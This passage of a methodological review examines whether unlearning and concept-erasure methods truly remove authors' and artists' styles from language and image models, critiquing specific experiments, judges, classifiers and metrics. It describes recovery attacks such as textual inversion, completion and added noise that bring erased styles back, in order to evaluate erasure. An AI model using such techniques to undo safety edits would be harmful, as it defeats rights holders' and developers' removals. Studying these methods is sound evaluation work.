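| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.15–0.35 |

Exact copies of forget-set passages fell to zero in both languages. Style scores also fell sharply but stayed above those of the untouched model, and the researchers concluded that NPO leaves detectable residual style. If the formula for the surviving share uses the untouched model as its reference, 9 to 21% of the gain from fine-tuning remained in English and 19 to 30% in Dutch. These percentages are meaningful only if the scores near 1.0 measured style and the untouched model is a fair reference, and both assumptions are doubtful.

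### Whether the authors' style survived

The fine-tuned English model reproduced practically every passage word for word, and the Dutch model did so for about 90% of the forget set. A judge that compares a text with a copy of itself will rate the style as identical. The fine-tuned models produced almost no text that was close in style without being a copy, although the researchers describe the high scores as stylistic appropriation that goes beyond verbatim memorisation. The fall from 1.0 to about 0.3 may therefore show only that the models stopped reciting the text. To measure stylistic memory before unlearning, the researchers would have had to ask the fine-tuned model for scenes that none of the authors had written.

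The retain set offers slightly better evidence. After unlearning, the English model still reproduced 55% of the retained passages exactly, and its writing-style score averaged 0.82. If every exact copy scored 1.0, the other outputs must have averaged about 0.60, well above the untouched model's score. But the same calculation puts their average BLEU score at about 0.49, so they still shared a lot of wording with the passages, and even the retain set does not cleanly separate style from copying.

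The comparison with the untouched model is also hard to interpret, because the models may have answered different prompts. According to the methods section, the untouched models received abstract scenarios and themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received the questions from training, with their characters, settings and instructions about style. But an appendix describes tests that compared the untouched and fine-tuned models on exactly the same prompts, which contradicts the methods section if both describe the same outputs.

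If the methods section is correct, the prompts alone could explain much of the similarity that remained after unlearning. Suppose one model is asked to write about a family quarrel, and another to write an indignant letter from a named niece to a named aunt in the style of a particular novel. The second prompt requires a first-person narrator who addresses her reader directly, and PSALM counts both features towards narrative voice. The prompt also supplies names that the output will share with the novel. The outputs that PSALM still rated very similar or near-identical after unlearning resembled the source especially in characters and world-building, which the prompts describe.

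Even with identical prompts, the untouched model would be a poor reference. It scored 0.18 for style against the English forget set but 0.30 against the English retain set, although the researchers had trained it on neither. That 0.12 gap must come from the choice of passages or prompts, and it is about as large as the residue they found in English.

The untouched model was also not fine-tuned on the retained passages, which share a period, translators and in some cases authors with the forgotten ones. A model fine-tuned on the retain set alone would probably write more like the forgotten passages than the untouched model does. If such a model scored 0.30 in English, the surviving share would lie between −7% and 7%, which is no evidence of residual capability. The researchers put their total compute at about 30 GPU-hours, with roughly four for fine-tuning, so they could have trained this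 reference model with little extra compute.

When the forget set contained only some of an author's books, the rest were in the retain set, so the model was supposed to keep that author's style. A high style score for such an author is the right result, even though it raises the average that the researchers read as residue. The appendices don't report separate scores for authors whose works were all in the forget set, but the researchers could still calculate them because they recorded who wrote the source of each output.

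The statistical test of the central claim also compares the wrong models. The researchers say they tested whether the unlearned models had returned to within 0.1 of the untouched models, and that none had. But the table of results compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on the retain set. An appendix repeats the claim about baselines, but the "baseline" score it gives for English plot similarity, 0.98, is the fine-tuned model's score. The untouched model averaged 0.27 on the content measures. The table shows that the researchers couldn't establish that unlearning had left the retained material alone, but it does not test whether style survived on the forget set. Even with the right models, failing to establish that two averages are within 0.1 of each other would not show that they differ, because a small or variable sample can produce the same result.

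### What the AI judge measured

PSALM performed well on the researchers' own validation set of 50 text pairs with known degrees of similarity. GPT-5-nano judged each pair five times, and 237 of the 250 scores fell within 0.2 of the intended value. Every pair designed to be clearly different scored exactly zero. But the pairs at the top of the scale were near-copies with changes such as new character names, and those at the bottom were deliberate opposites. The set did not include two independent passages by one author, or two by different authors of the same period. The validation therefore shows that the judge applies the instructions consistently, but not that a high score identifies an author.

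PSALM also compares each output with one passage from the model's training data. An author's style varies between, say, a comic dialogue and a funeral scene, so an output can resemble the author's work in general but not that passage. An output that paraphrases the passage can also reproduce its sentence rhythm even if the model has no wider knowledge of the author.

*SeenRef* (2026) indicates how much the choice of comparison text can matter. In its experiments, AI judges saw three texts by a writer and chose between the output of a model tuned on that writer and the output of a model tuned on someone else. Guessing would have been right half the time. When the three texts came from the training data, Claude judges picked the writer's own model 75.4% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 85.9% of the time. With texts that no model had trained on, these figures fell to 63.4% and 70.7%, so nearly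 half of the apparent recognition of style depended on showing the judges training texts. The judges could still recognise something of the writer without them, which is encouraging for an audit.

Translation adds another uncertainty, because the translating models may have replaced some of the authors' habits with their own. The researchers accepted any fluent translation that preserved the meaning, even if it paraphrased the original. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* found that embeddings still carried signals of authorial style after language models had rewritten text. But those models were imitating a given author's style, unlike the models that translated the Dutch passages. If the eleven authors now share a translator's style, a model can learn it from the retained passages and appear to remember the forgotten ones.

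The experiment could underestimate the residue because the researchers generated only one answer to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model nearly always choose its most probable words. *Leak@k*, a study of repeated sampling from unlearned models, found that supposedly forgotten knowledge reappears when a tester draws many answers at realistic settings. Style might reappear in the same way. If an unlearned model produced a convincing pastiche in one answer out of fifty, the Dutch experiment would probably miss it.

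### A fantasy novel and its fan fiction

Fan fiction can be used to test forgetting on text that is related to a novel but does not reproduce it. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels, which they call Book X, with the other eleven as the retain set. Book X was published after the cutoff for Llama-3's original training data, so the model could not have been trained on it before the experiment.

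They then applied Min-K% Prob to sentences from the fan fiction. This measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to the least probable tokens in a sentence. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the sentence. The researchers also calculated how far each sentence lay from its 100 nearest neighbours in Book X, using the average activations of the model's last layer as coordinates. Sentences farther from the novel appeared less thoroughly unlearned. Jia and colleagues concluded that Min-K% Prob is unreliable, because fan fiction builds on the novel and so should also show the effects of unlearning.

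However, they had also trained the model directly on the fan fiction, which they put in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The training text totaled 81.90 megabytes, including 0.63 from Book X and 33.85 from the other novels. The remaining 47.4 megabytes (58%) must be fan fiction. Min-K% Prob estimates whether a text was in the training data, and these sentences were in it.

This undermines the inference from the fan fiction to the novel. A reference model retrained without Book X would still have been trained on the fan fiction, so it would presumably assign those sentences high probability. It would also have learned the novel's characters and setting from them. An auditor would expect the observed pattern if NPO mainly lowered the probability of sentences resembling the novel and left the probability of less similar fan fiction unchanged. The experiment still gives developers reason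 to doubt that unlearning a novel will also remove what the model learned from derivative works, but it does not show that knowledge acquired from the novel itself survived.

Rights holders face the same problem in practice. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and Allouah (2026) point out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a book may not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in the training data support the behaviour. They tested methods of assembling forget sets for songs and books. A method that took the evaluation into account nearly eliminated the targeted text, but it also substantially suppressed other text and reduced general ability, to a degree that varied between models. Adding all the fan fiction to the forget set might therefore remove more of the novel's influence but also suppress other writing.

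### Surrogate test sets

Most novels have no convenient collection of fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues generated their surrogate sets automatically. They start from the model before unlearning and train a copy of it briefly on the forget set. Then the original model continues a sentence from the forget set. An optimisation step searches for tokens that push the result away from the forget set in embedding space, and the model rephrases what it has. During the rephrasing, each new token comes from a weighted mixture of the two models' predictions,

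$$S=w\,P_f+(1-w)\,P_0,\qquad w>\tfrac12,$$

where $P_0$ is the prediction of the original model and $P_f$ that of the copy with extra training. The larger weight on $P_f$ favours words that the forget set makes more likely. The procedure repeats the separation and rephrasing several times.

A finished sentence must pass three filters. First, the extra training must have raised the sentence's probability by more than it raised the probability of at least a quarter of the forget-set sentences. This is the evidence that the sentence contains something learnable from the forget set. Second, the sentence's average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set must be at least 1.5 times what is typical within that set. Third, the original model must assign the sentence a high enough probability for it to read as fluent prose. For example, if a character named Mira binds a storm with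 a copper ring in a novel, a surrogate might be a sentence about how sailors had always trusted copper in bad weather, which shares an idea with the novel but little of its wording.

Besides Book X, the forget sets were toxic online comments and text about biological weapons. Unlearning each of the three from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, by both methods, produced 18 unlearned models. The researchers then applied seven measures to 100 surrogate sentences and to samples from the forget set:

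- Likelihood is the probability that the model gives to a sentence.
- The zlib ratio compares that likelihood with how well a standard compression program shrinks the sentence.
- Min-K% Prob looks at a sentence's least probable tokens.
- Min-K%++ adjusts the same calculation for how probable other tokens were.
- The memorisation measure counts how many of a sentence's tokens the model reproduces after an optimised prompt of fixed length.
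- Orthogonalisation estimates the change that unlearning made to the weights, reverses it, and measures likelihood again.
- Logit lens reads predictions from an earlier layer, in case unlearning changed only the later ones.

For each measure, Jia and colleagues subtracted the forget set's average from the surrogate set's and divided by the pooled standard deviation. They counted the two sets' results as inconsistent if the difference exceeded half a standard deviation. The 61.1% is how often a single measure gave inconsistent results for the two sets, not how often the seven measures disagreed with each other. The breakdown by forget set is more informative than the total.

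| Forget set | Comparisons | Inconsistent | Surrogate appeared less forgotten | Surrogate appeared more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book X | 42 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Biological weapons text | 42 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 126 | 77 | 68 | 9 |

The novel produced by far the most consistent pattern. Repeating the unlearning of Book X four times on Llama-3 gave the same gap each time, so chance in a single run can't explain it. The contrast between the forget sets also fits the finding in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) that unlearning evaluation results vary significantly from task to task.

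The procedure deliberately keeps sentences far from the forget set, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often related text escapes unlearning in ordinary use. The gap generally widened as Jia and colleagues raised the distance requirement, and when they lowered it to the typical distance within the forget set, some of the differences were close to zero. They present the surrogates as counterexamples that can prove a measure wrong, and a biased selection is acceptable for that purpose.

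A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not compare the results with the model's scores before unlearning. A language model wrote the surrogate sentences, and models tend to assign such sentences higher probability than human prose. The fluency filter also removes improbable ones. Since most of the seven measures depend on probability, the surrogates might have scored higher than the novel even before unlearning, and a gap that was already present would not show that unlearning had missed anything. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how much each score changed after unlearning, and preferably how a model not trained on Book X scored the same sentences.

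The researchers left out comparisons with retrained models because retraining is too expensive for large language models. But it would have cost only a modest amount for Book X and Llama-3, because the novel was absent from the original training data. They could have fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3 on everything except Book X. Comparing against that model would also have shown how much the fan fiction contributes to the surrogates. The original model was trained on the fan fiction, so some surrogate sentences could have come from there, and the first filter would accept them whenever training on the novel made them more likely.

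The surrogates also mix knowledge with style. Training on Book X can make a sentence more probable because of its names, ideas or structure, and the filter can't separate these causes. Repeated rephrasing by a model probably removes much of the novelist's own sentence structure. A vocabulary analysis placed 87% of the surrogates within the five largest topics of the forget set, which suggests that they share its subject matter.

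### Adding a stylometric test

For the Dutch experiment, a stylometric test would need text that the models had never read, written by the same authors. KB's *Digital Library for Dutch Literature (DBNL) dataset*, from the national library of the Netherlands, supplies machine-readable full texts of books in the collection the researchers used. They sampled only about three works per author, so the more productive authors should have others available. The experimenter would set these aside and translate them with the same models and instructions as the training passages.

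The experimenter would then check whether a measure such as Cosine Delta could still match each translated work to the right author among the eleven. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. If the measure did little better, the translators would have removed too much of the style for the test to work, and the experimenter would have to choose authors who wrote in modern Dutch or English.

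Four models would answer the same prompts: the untouched Llama, the model fine-tuned on all the passages, the unlearned model, and a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The test would include only authors whose works were all in the forget set. Prompts would name the author but describe neutral scenes, such as a delayed journey or an argument about money, with no characters or places from the books. Before scoring, the experimenter would delete from the answers any sentence that closely matched a training passage.

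For each author $a$ and model $m$, the experimenter could calculate

$$C_m(a)=\text{similarity to } a\text{'s unseen works}-\text{average similarity to the other authors' unseen works},$$

using the cosine between lists of word-frequency z-scores. Subtracting the second term removes whatever all eleven authors share, including the translators' habits. The residual style is then $C_{\text{unlearned}}(a)-C_{\text{reference}}(a)$, where the reference is the model fine-tuned on the retain set. The positive control is $C_{\text{fine-tuned}}(a)-C_{\text{reference}}(a)$. If it is near zero, the fine-tuned model learned to recite the authors without learning to write like them, and there is no stylistic memory for NPO to remove. That outcome is quite possible for a one-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer each prompt with one fixed passage. The experimenter could respond by training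 a larger model on continuous text from the books.

The list of candidates should also include the untouched model's ordinary prose. *Beyond the surface* (2025) used stylometry to analyze GPT-4o's imitations of authors and found that giving the model examples brought the imitations closer to the originals, but that they still overlapped significantly with generic GPT output.

A language model might be able to score short answers individually, as an alternative to joining them together to get reliable verdicts. Hicke and Mimno (2025) report in *Looking for the inner music* that language models can identify the characteristics of much shorter literary passages than scholars had thought feasible with traditional methods.

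Human readers could provide a further check. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* describes a study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 authors. Participants compared passages side by side without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The same blind comparison would work with passages from the unlearned and reference models.

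Jia and colleagues' design would need different changes. At 0.63 megabytes, Book X contains roughly 110,000 words. The experimenter could keep a third of it out of all training, which would leave about seven samples of 5,000 words to represent the novelist's style. The reference model would be Llama-3 fine-tuned on the other eleven novels. The experimenter would have to remove any of those by the same novelist, because otherwise the model could keep her style without having failed to forget Book X.

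The experimenter would also have to treat the fan fiction the same way for every model. Leaving it out of training would show what the model had learned from Book X alone. Including it in every model's training data would show what unlearning Book X achieves when derivative works remain, which is the more realistic case for a famous book.

In the version that leaves out the fan fiction, its writers could serve as the rival candidates in an attribution test, much as Baum and Thompson did for the disputed Oz book. They share the novel's characters, places and invented vocabulary, but not the novelist's writing habits. Each model would write new scenes set in the world of Book X from prompts that supplied the necessary names and facts. The measure would then show whether each scene was closer to the withheld chapters or to the fan-fiction writers' work. Since every candidate writes about the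 same world, a model could not score well merely by remembering the plot.

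## Artists' styles removed from image generators

Researchers who erase styles from image generators routinely test whether the edited model can still produce them, a kind of test that is missing for language models. They ask the model for a picture in the erased style, then use a style classifier to check the result, as Delta would be used to check prose.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it, usually over many steps, until a picture is left. Layers called cross-attention pass information from the prompt into the picture, so the words "Van Gogh" push it towards swirling brushwork. Many erasure methods change how the model responds to the artist's name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares several erasure methods. One of them, ESD, trains the model to steer away from the style when the prompt names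 it. Another, UCE, calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the artist's name pushes the picture towards something else while other chosen names keep their effect. A third, the task-vector method, trains a copy of the model to be better at the style, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction to the copy's.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's activations for prompts with and without the target, finds where they are stronger with the target, and overwrites those activations with ones from unrelated prompts during image generation. Anyone who has the weights can skip this step, so ActErase can suppress a style but not remove it.

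To test whether a style has been erased, the tester generates pictures from prompts that name it. A classifier trained on labelled paintings then scores each picture against every style on its list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the requested style scores highest, and successful erasure should lower it.

### Ten styles in SD-Turbo

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on SD-Turbo, which can make a picture in one step. Before erasure, the classifier recognised the requested style in 87.10% of the pictures. The researchers then erased each of ten styles in turn, using five published methods and their own modified version of each. Depending on the method, the classifier then recognised the erased style in an average of 6.40% to 31.80% of the pictures. The table gives the percentages for the five published versions,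 each of which averaged at least 19.20%.

| Erased style | Unedited | AGE | EAP | RECELER | ESD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 95 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 98 | 100 |
| Monet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 88 | 53 |
| Picasso | 100 | 81 | 90 | 1 | 18 | 80 |
| Baroque | 86 | 34 | 30 | 18 | 41 | 78 |
| Shin-hanga | 86 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | 87 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubism | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
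| Mean of all ten | 87.1 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

The three styles left out of the table, Fauvism, Pointillism and Pop Art, fell to 1% or less under every method. AGE nearly eliminated six of the ten styles but left Impressionism and Monet untouched. The averages therefore describe few individual styles, and an auditor acting for one artist needs that artist's own score.

Monet's case also depends on what counts as his style. A model that no longer connects his name with his paintings may still produce generic Impressionist pictures, which the classifier may accept as his. To test whether Monet's own style survived, the classifier would have to tell his work apart from that of the painters closest to him.

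The classifier recognised only 28% of the Cubist pictures from the unedited model, although the researchers say they chose styles that SD-Turbo draws well. The scores are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests 100 pictures per style. By the rule of three, if the classifier recognises none of 100 pictures as Cubist, its hit rate is below about 3%. But if it recognises only 28% of Cubist pictures, as many as 11% of the edited model's pictures could still be Cubist.

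A lower score on the erased style can also come from general damage to the image generator. After RECELER erased a style, accuracy on the other nine averaged 58.57%, compared with 81.90% after ACE. Some of RECELER's success may therefore come from making every style less recognisable. The modified RECELER had the best erasure score, 6.40%, and the worst retention score, 55.22%. When this version erased Cubism, accuracy on the other nine styles fell from 93.67% to 31.33%. ACE also reduced accuracy on Cubism to zero, but accuracy on the other nine was still 88.89%.

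Even with the same prompt, an edited model may avoid the target when it starts from one sample of noise but produce it from another. Komaei Koma and colleagues designed their modifications to address this weakness in both erasure and testing. Their procedure searches for starting noise that brings the target back, trains the model to suppress the target from that noise, and repeats the search on the updated model. The benefit for styles varied greatly, with average accuracy falling from 19.20% to 6.40% for RECELER but only from 31.80% to 31.40% for EAP.

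In their test on explicit images, with one picture for each of 200 prompts, the modified AGE produced 15 explicit pictures and the published version produced 13. With 20 pictures per prompt, the modified version produced fewer, 308 against 374. An audit that used one starting point per prompt would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### A classifier that could not recognise Leonardo

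A control in Sun and colleagues' test of ActErase failed completely. They used 50 prompts for each of three artists and recorded how often the classifier placed the right artist first, in the top three and in the top five. The table gives these shares in that order.

| Model | Van Gogh | Leonardo da Vinci | Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.98 / 1.00 |
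| ESD | 0.36 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.30 / 0.56 |
| UCE | 0.02 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.30 / 0.56 |
| ActErase | 0.00 / 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.14 / 0.30 |

The top-1 score for Leonardo can't show whether erasure removed his style, because it is zero for the unedited model as well as for every erasure method. The classifier never ranked him first, even before erasure. The top-3 score is little better. Assuming one image per prompt, it fell from 5 hits in 50 to none, which is just short of significance in a two-sided exact test (p = 0.056). Only the top-5 score, which fell from 13 hits to one or a few, gives reasonable evidence of a change.

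Picasso's scores show why top-3 and top-5 accuracy are useful even when the control works. The classifier ranked him first for only a fifth of the unedited model's pictures but in the top three for 98%, so it usually detected his style even when it ranked another artist first. Judged by top-1 accuracy, ESD removed his style entirely, but the classifier still ranked him in the top five for more than half of the pictures. If the classifier had 100 artists to choose from, random ranking would put him in the top five 5% of the time.

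A wide list is also a looser test, because a picture can resemble Picasso's work more than most other artists' work without being a good imitation. The best solution is to report all three scores alongside the unedited model's scores, which can also help in choosing the main score.

The prompts also weaken the test, because each combined a painting's title with the artist's name. The classifier could therefore have recognised a famous composition instead of the artist's style. The test would then measure whether the generator remembered particular works, much as a language model can seem skilled at a style when it is reciting a novel. The paper also identifies the classifier inconsistently. The text names a style classifier from an earlier study of attacks, but the table's caption names Q16, which detects inappropriate images and could not have identified artists.

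### Measures that rank the methods differently

There are several alternatives to the classifier. CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a shared space, can measure how well a picture matches a phrase such as an artist's name. LPIPS compares two pictures using the activations of a vision network and gives a higher score the less alike they look. Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) are the visual counterpart of style embeddings for text. Gram distance compares statistics of texture and colour.

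*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applied all four measures to its own method, CAPE, and to seven others, using seven artists, three prompts per artist and five random seeds. Higher numbers are supposed to mean stronger suppression.

| Method | Fall in CLIP match | LPIPS-based score | CSD distance | Gram distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | **4.88** | 0.0907 | 0.2744 | 0.1077 |
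| ESD-x | 4.30 | 0.1005 | **0.3657** | 0.0971 |
| CAPE | 3.01 | **0.1524** | 0.2478 | **0.1489** |

Each of the three methods ranks first on at least one measure, so a developer could present any of them as the winner. The CSD and Gram columns measure how much the edited picture differs from the unedited one, and any large change can increase them, including a ruined background. They therefore don't show whether the edited picture still looks like a Van Gogh. To test that, an auditor would need to measure its distance from genuine Van Goghs and from paintings by other artists.

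*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses LPIPS to compare generated pictures with the erased artist's real works. But LPIPS responds to subject and composition as well as style, so a model that produced a photograph of a car when prompted for a Van Gogh landscape would probably score well. Zhang and colleagues try to correct for this by using a reference picture with the same style but different content. They measure how much farther the edited picture is from the reference than the unedited picture was. This removes the initial difference in content, but not any change in content that the edit causes.

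CLIP scores can also differ sharply from a classifier's results. When Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ordinary prompts, the pictures from gradient ascent had the highest average CLIP match to the erased concept, so it seemed the least successful method. But an object classifier recognised the target in only 0.6% of its pictures, the second-best result. The CLIP average also included artists, whom the object classifier could not score, but they were only three of the thirteen concepts.

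Shi and colleagues add a multimodal model, GPT-5, as judge. They erased the styles of Van Gogh and the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan, then had GPT-5 identify the style of pictures generated from prompts about ten artists. They counted how often it still named the erased artist and how often it correctly named the others. The second count helps check both the judge and the image model, but it doesn't establish that the judge can recognise McKernan's style. If GPT-5 rarely named her for the unedited model's pictures, the test would repeat the Leonardo problem.

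Sun and colleagues also measure general quality on pictures of everyday scenes. They use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, and FID to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Neither measures style, but both can show that a model is broken. A method called AdaVD cut Van Gogh's top-1 score to 0.02, the same as UCE, but raised FID from 17.00 to 166.50. AdaVD would have looked like an excellent eraser if judged by the classifier alone. The damage may reflect how Sun and colleagues ran AdaVD, since Shi and colleagues found that it erased flowers and dog breeds with little loss of quality.

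### Avoidance and destruction

All these measures describe what a model draws when someone requests the style with an ordinary prompt. Lu and colleagues asked whether the model could still draw it by other means, and proposed two accounts of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the model when a prompt names the target but leaves what the model learned about it in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the target improbable, so the model is still guided towards it but produces something similar instead. These accounts correspond closely to suppression and removal.

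They used four families of test to tell the two apart:

- Optimised inputs: a search finds a prompt or an artificial word that makes the edited model produce the target.
- Visual context: the edited model fills a hole in a picture of the target, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
- Extra noise: the tester adds noise between steps, so that the model explores pictures it would normally miss.
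- Tracing: the tester strengthens the edit gradually and follows what replaces the target.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. Textual inversion searches for an artificial word. In the completion test, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column gives accuracy on concepts that were not erased.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
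|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Every method looked successful on ordinary prompts. Textual inversion brought the target back in most pictures from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, and in about a third of those from ESD-u. STEREO resisted textual inversion but not completion. In the tracing test, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace the target with the same thing each time, while the two ESD variants gave varied replacements, which fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance. The methods that best resisted recovery of the target also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

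These recoveries are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they appear, because most of the tests supply information about the target. Textual inversion was designed to teach models new subjects, and it trained each artificial word on 100 pictures for 3,000 steps, so some of UCE's 71.2% may be new learning. In the completion test, the original model has already laid out the picture, and a model never trained on the target might finish it convincingly. The noise test made 24 variants for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target, which would raise any model's score. Running the same tests on a model trained without the target would show how much of each score comes from the test itself.

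The filling test has the same defect in a more obvious form. The edited models scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, not far below the original model's 77.7%. But the hole covered only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier processed the entire picture, including the part the tester had supplied.

The evidence on artists is thinner still. Only three of the thirteen concepts were artists (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), and the other ten were objects. The main text mentions a style classifier, but according to the appendix, the classification scores cover only the objects, and the researchers used CLIP to score artists. The best evidence on style is therefore a few example pictures. A UCE model returned to Van Gogh's style after the original model had completed just five steps, and a task-vector model that had largely resisted textual inversion filled in the missing part of *Starry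 Night* recognisably.

### How widely a style is spread through the model

Styles seem harder to erase than objects. In the SD-Turbo experiments, the same methods reduced recognition of erased objects, such as churches and golf balls, from 83.18% to 0.40% or less, but left average style accuracy at 6.40% or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an artist's style depends on more of the model's components than an object does.

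To test this, they took an original model and an edited one, copied a single cross-attention layer from the edited model into the original, and measured how much the response to the target fell. They repeated this for each of the 16 layers and calculated $p_u$, the share of the total fall that came from layer $u$, counting any rise as zero. Their measure of dispersion is

$$N=\frac{1}{16\sum_{u=1}^{16}p_u^2}.$$

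$N$ equals 1 if all the layers contribute equally and 1/16 if only one layer contributes, so $16N$ can be read as an effective number of layers. The averages below come from more than 70 successfully erased concepts of each kind.

| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, $N$ | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Effective number of layers | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of the strongest layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
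| Share of the five strongest | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

The large gap between artists and celebrities is hard to interpret, because the researchers scored styles and objects with CLIP but celebrities with face recognition. A face recogniser may not respond to small changes and then fail suddenly, which would make a few layers appear responsible for most of the effect. The gap between styles and objects, both scored with CLIP, is only about one layer. Random error could account for some of it, since it makes layers that do nothing appear to contribute slightly and so evens out the shares. The experiment also shows where an edit takes effect, which may not be where the model stores the style.

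Erasing an artist's style also damaged other concepts. The researchers measured this damage on 24 concepts for each target, eight each in near, middle and far groups. With CSD as the style measure, the damage from erasing an artist was spread almost evenly, with 34.5% on near concepts and 32.5% on far ones. For erased objects, the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. A tester who checked only similar artists would therefore miss much of the damage.

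Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found further signs of dispersion with a sparse autoencoder trained on another image model. They tried to suppress five styles, including Monet, Van Gogh and cyberpunk. Increasing the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 in each block of the network generally weakened the styles without removing them. They judged this from example pictures, so the evidence is suggestive at best. They also excluded features that were active for more than 90% of prompts, assuming they were too generic to matter, but these included many of the features that carried the cyberpunk style.

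### What carries over to text

Unlearning methods for language models that spare ordinary words may have the same flaw as the filter that removed many of the cyberpunk features. This is only an analogy, but an experimenter could test it by unlearning the same novelist with and without sparing ordinary words, then comparing the styles that remain.

The design of the image tests transfers more directly. A tester can generate prose from several random seeds and record where Delta ranks the erased novelist among the candidates. Checks for side effects should include authors who resemble the novelist and authors who don't.

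Some prompts should also describe the style without naming the author. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting Van Gogh's name from requests did not stop an image model from imitating him when the prompt described his brushwork or disguised his name. Similarly, a language model that has lost only the link between a novelist's name and her style might still imitate her if the prompt describes her sentences.

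The tester must also decide how broadly to define the target. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. The same question arises for a novelist and her imitators.

A text sample provides much less evidence than a picture. A classifier can attribute a single picture, so 100 pictures yield 100 attributions. If a reliable attribution takes 5,000 words of text, 100 attributions require half a million words from each model, and a novelist's style may drift within a 5,000-word passage.

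Tests that supply context also transfer badly to language models. The nearest equivalent of completing a picture would be having the model continue the opening of a chapter, which has the same weakness as putting samples of the author's writing in the prompt.

The finding about dispersion may not hold for text either. In the image models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, so someone editing the model has a distinct place to intervene. Most language models process the author's name and the generated prose in the same layers. To find out how widely a novelist's style is spread, an experimenter would have to repeat the layer-swapping procedure on a language model, with a stylometric score in place of CLIP.

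## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

Some erasure methods edit the vector that a model computes for a text so that nobody can predict a chosen property, such as the writer's gender or identity, from it. A leading example is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor can recover the property after LEACE is applied. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, which include most of the measures a stylometrist would use.

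### The theorem

Let $X$ be the vector for a text and $Z$ the text's author, one of several candidates. A linear predictor gives the candidates the scores $b+AX$, and a loss function $L$ penalises poor scores. The loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that most probes minimise. A constant predictor gives every text the same scores.

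The theorem states that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every author } i .$$

In other words, every author must have the same mean vector. Belrose and colleagues call this condition linear guardedness.

Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average. If the means are equal, then for each author

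$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+AX,i)\mid Z=i\big]\;\ge\; L\big(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i],\,i\big)=L\big(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,i\big).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so every linear predictor does no better than some constant guess.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. That guess gives each author a probability $p_i$ equal to the author's share of the texts. Since no change to the weights can lower the loss, its gradient must be zero:

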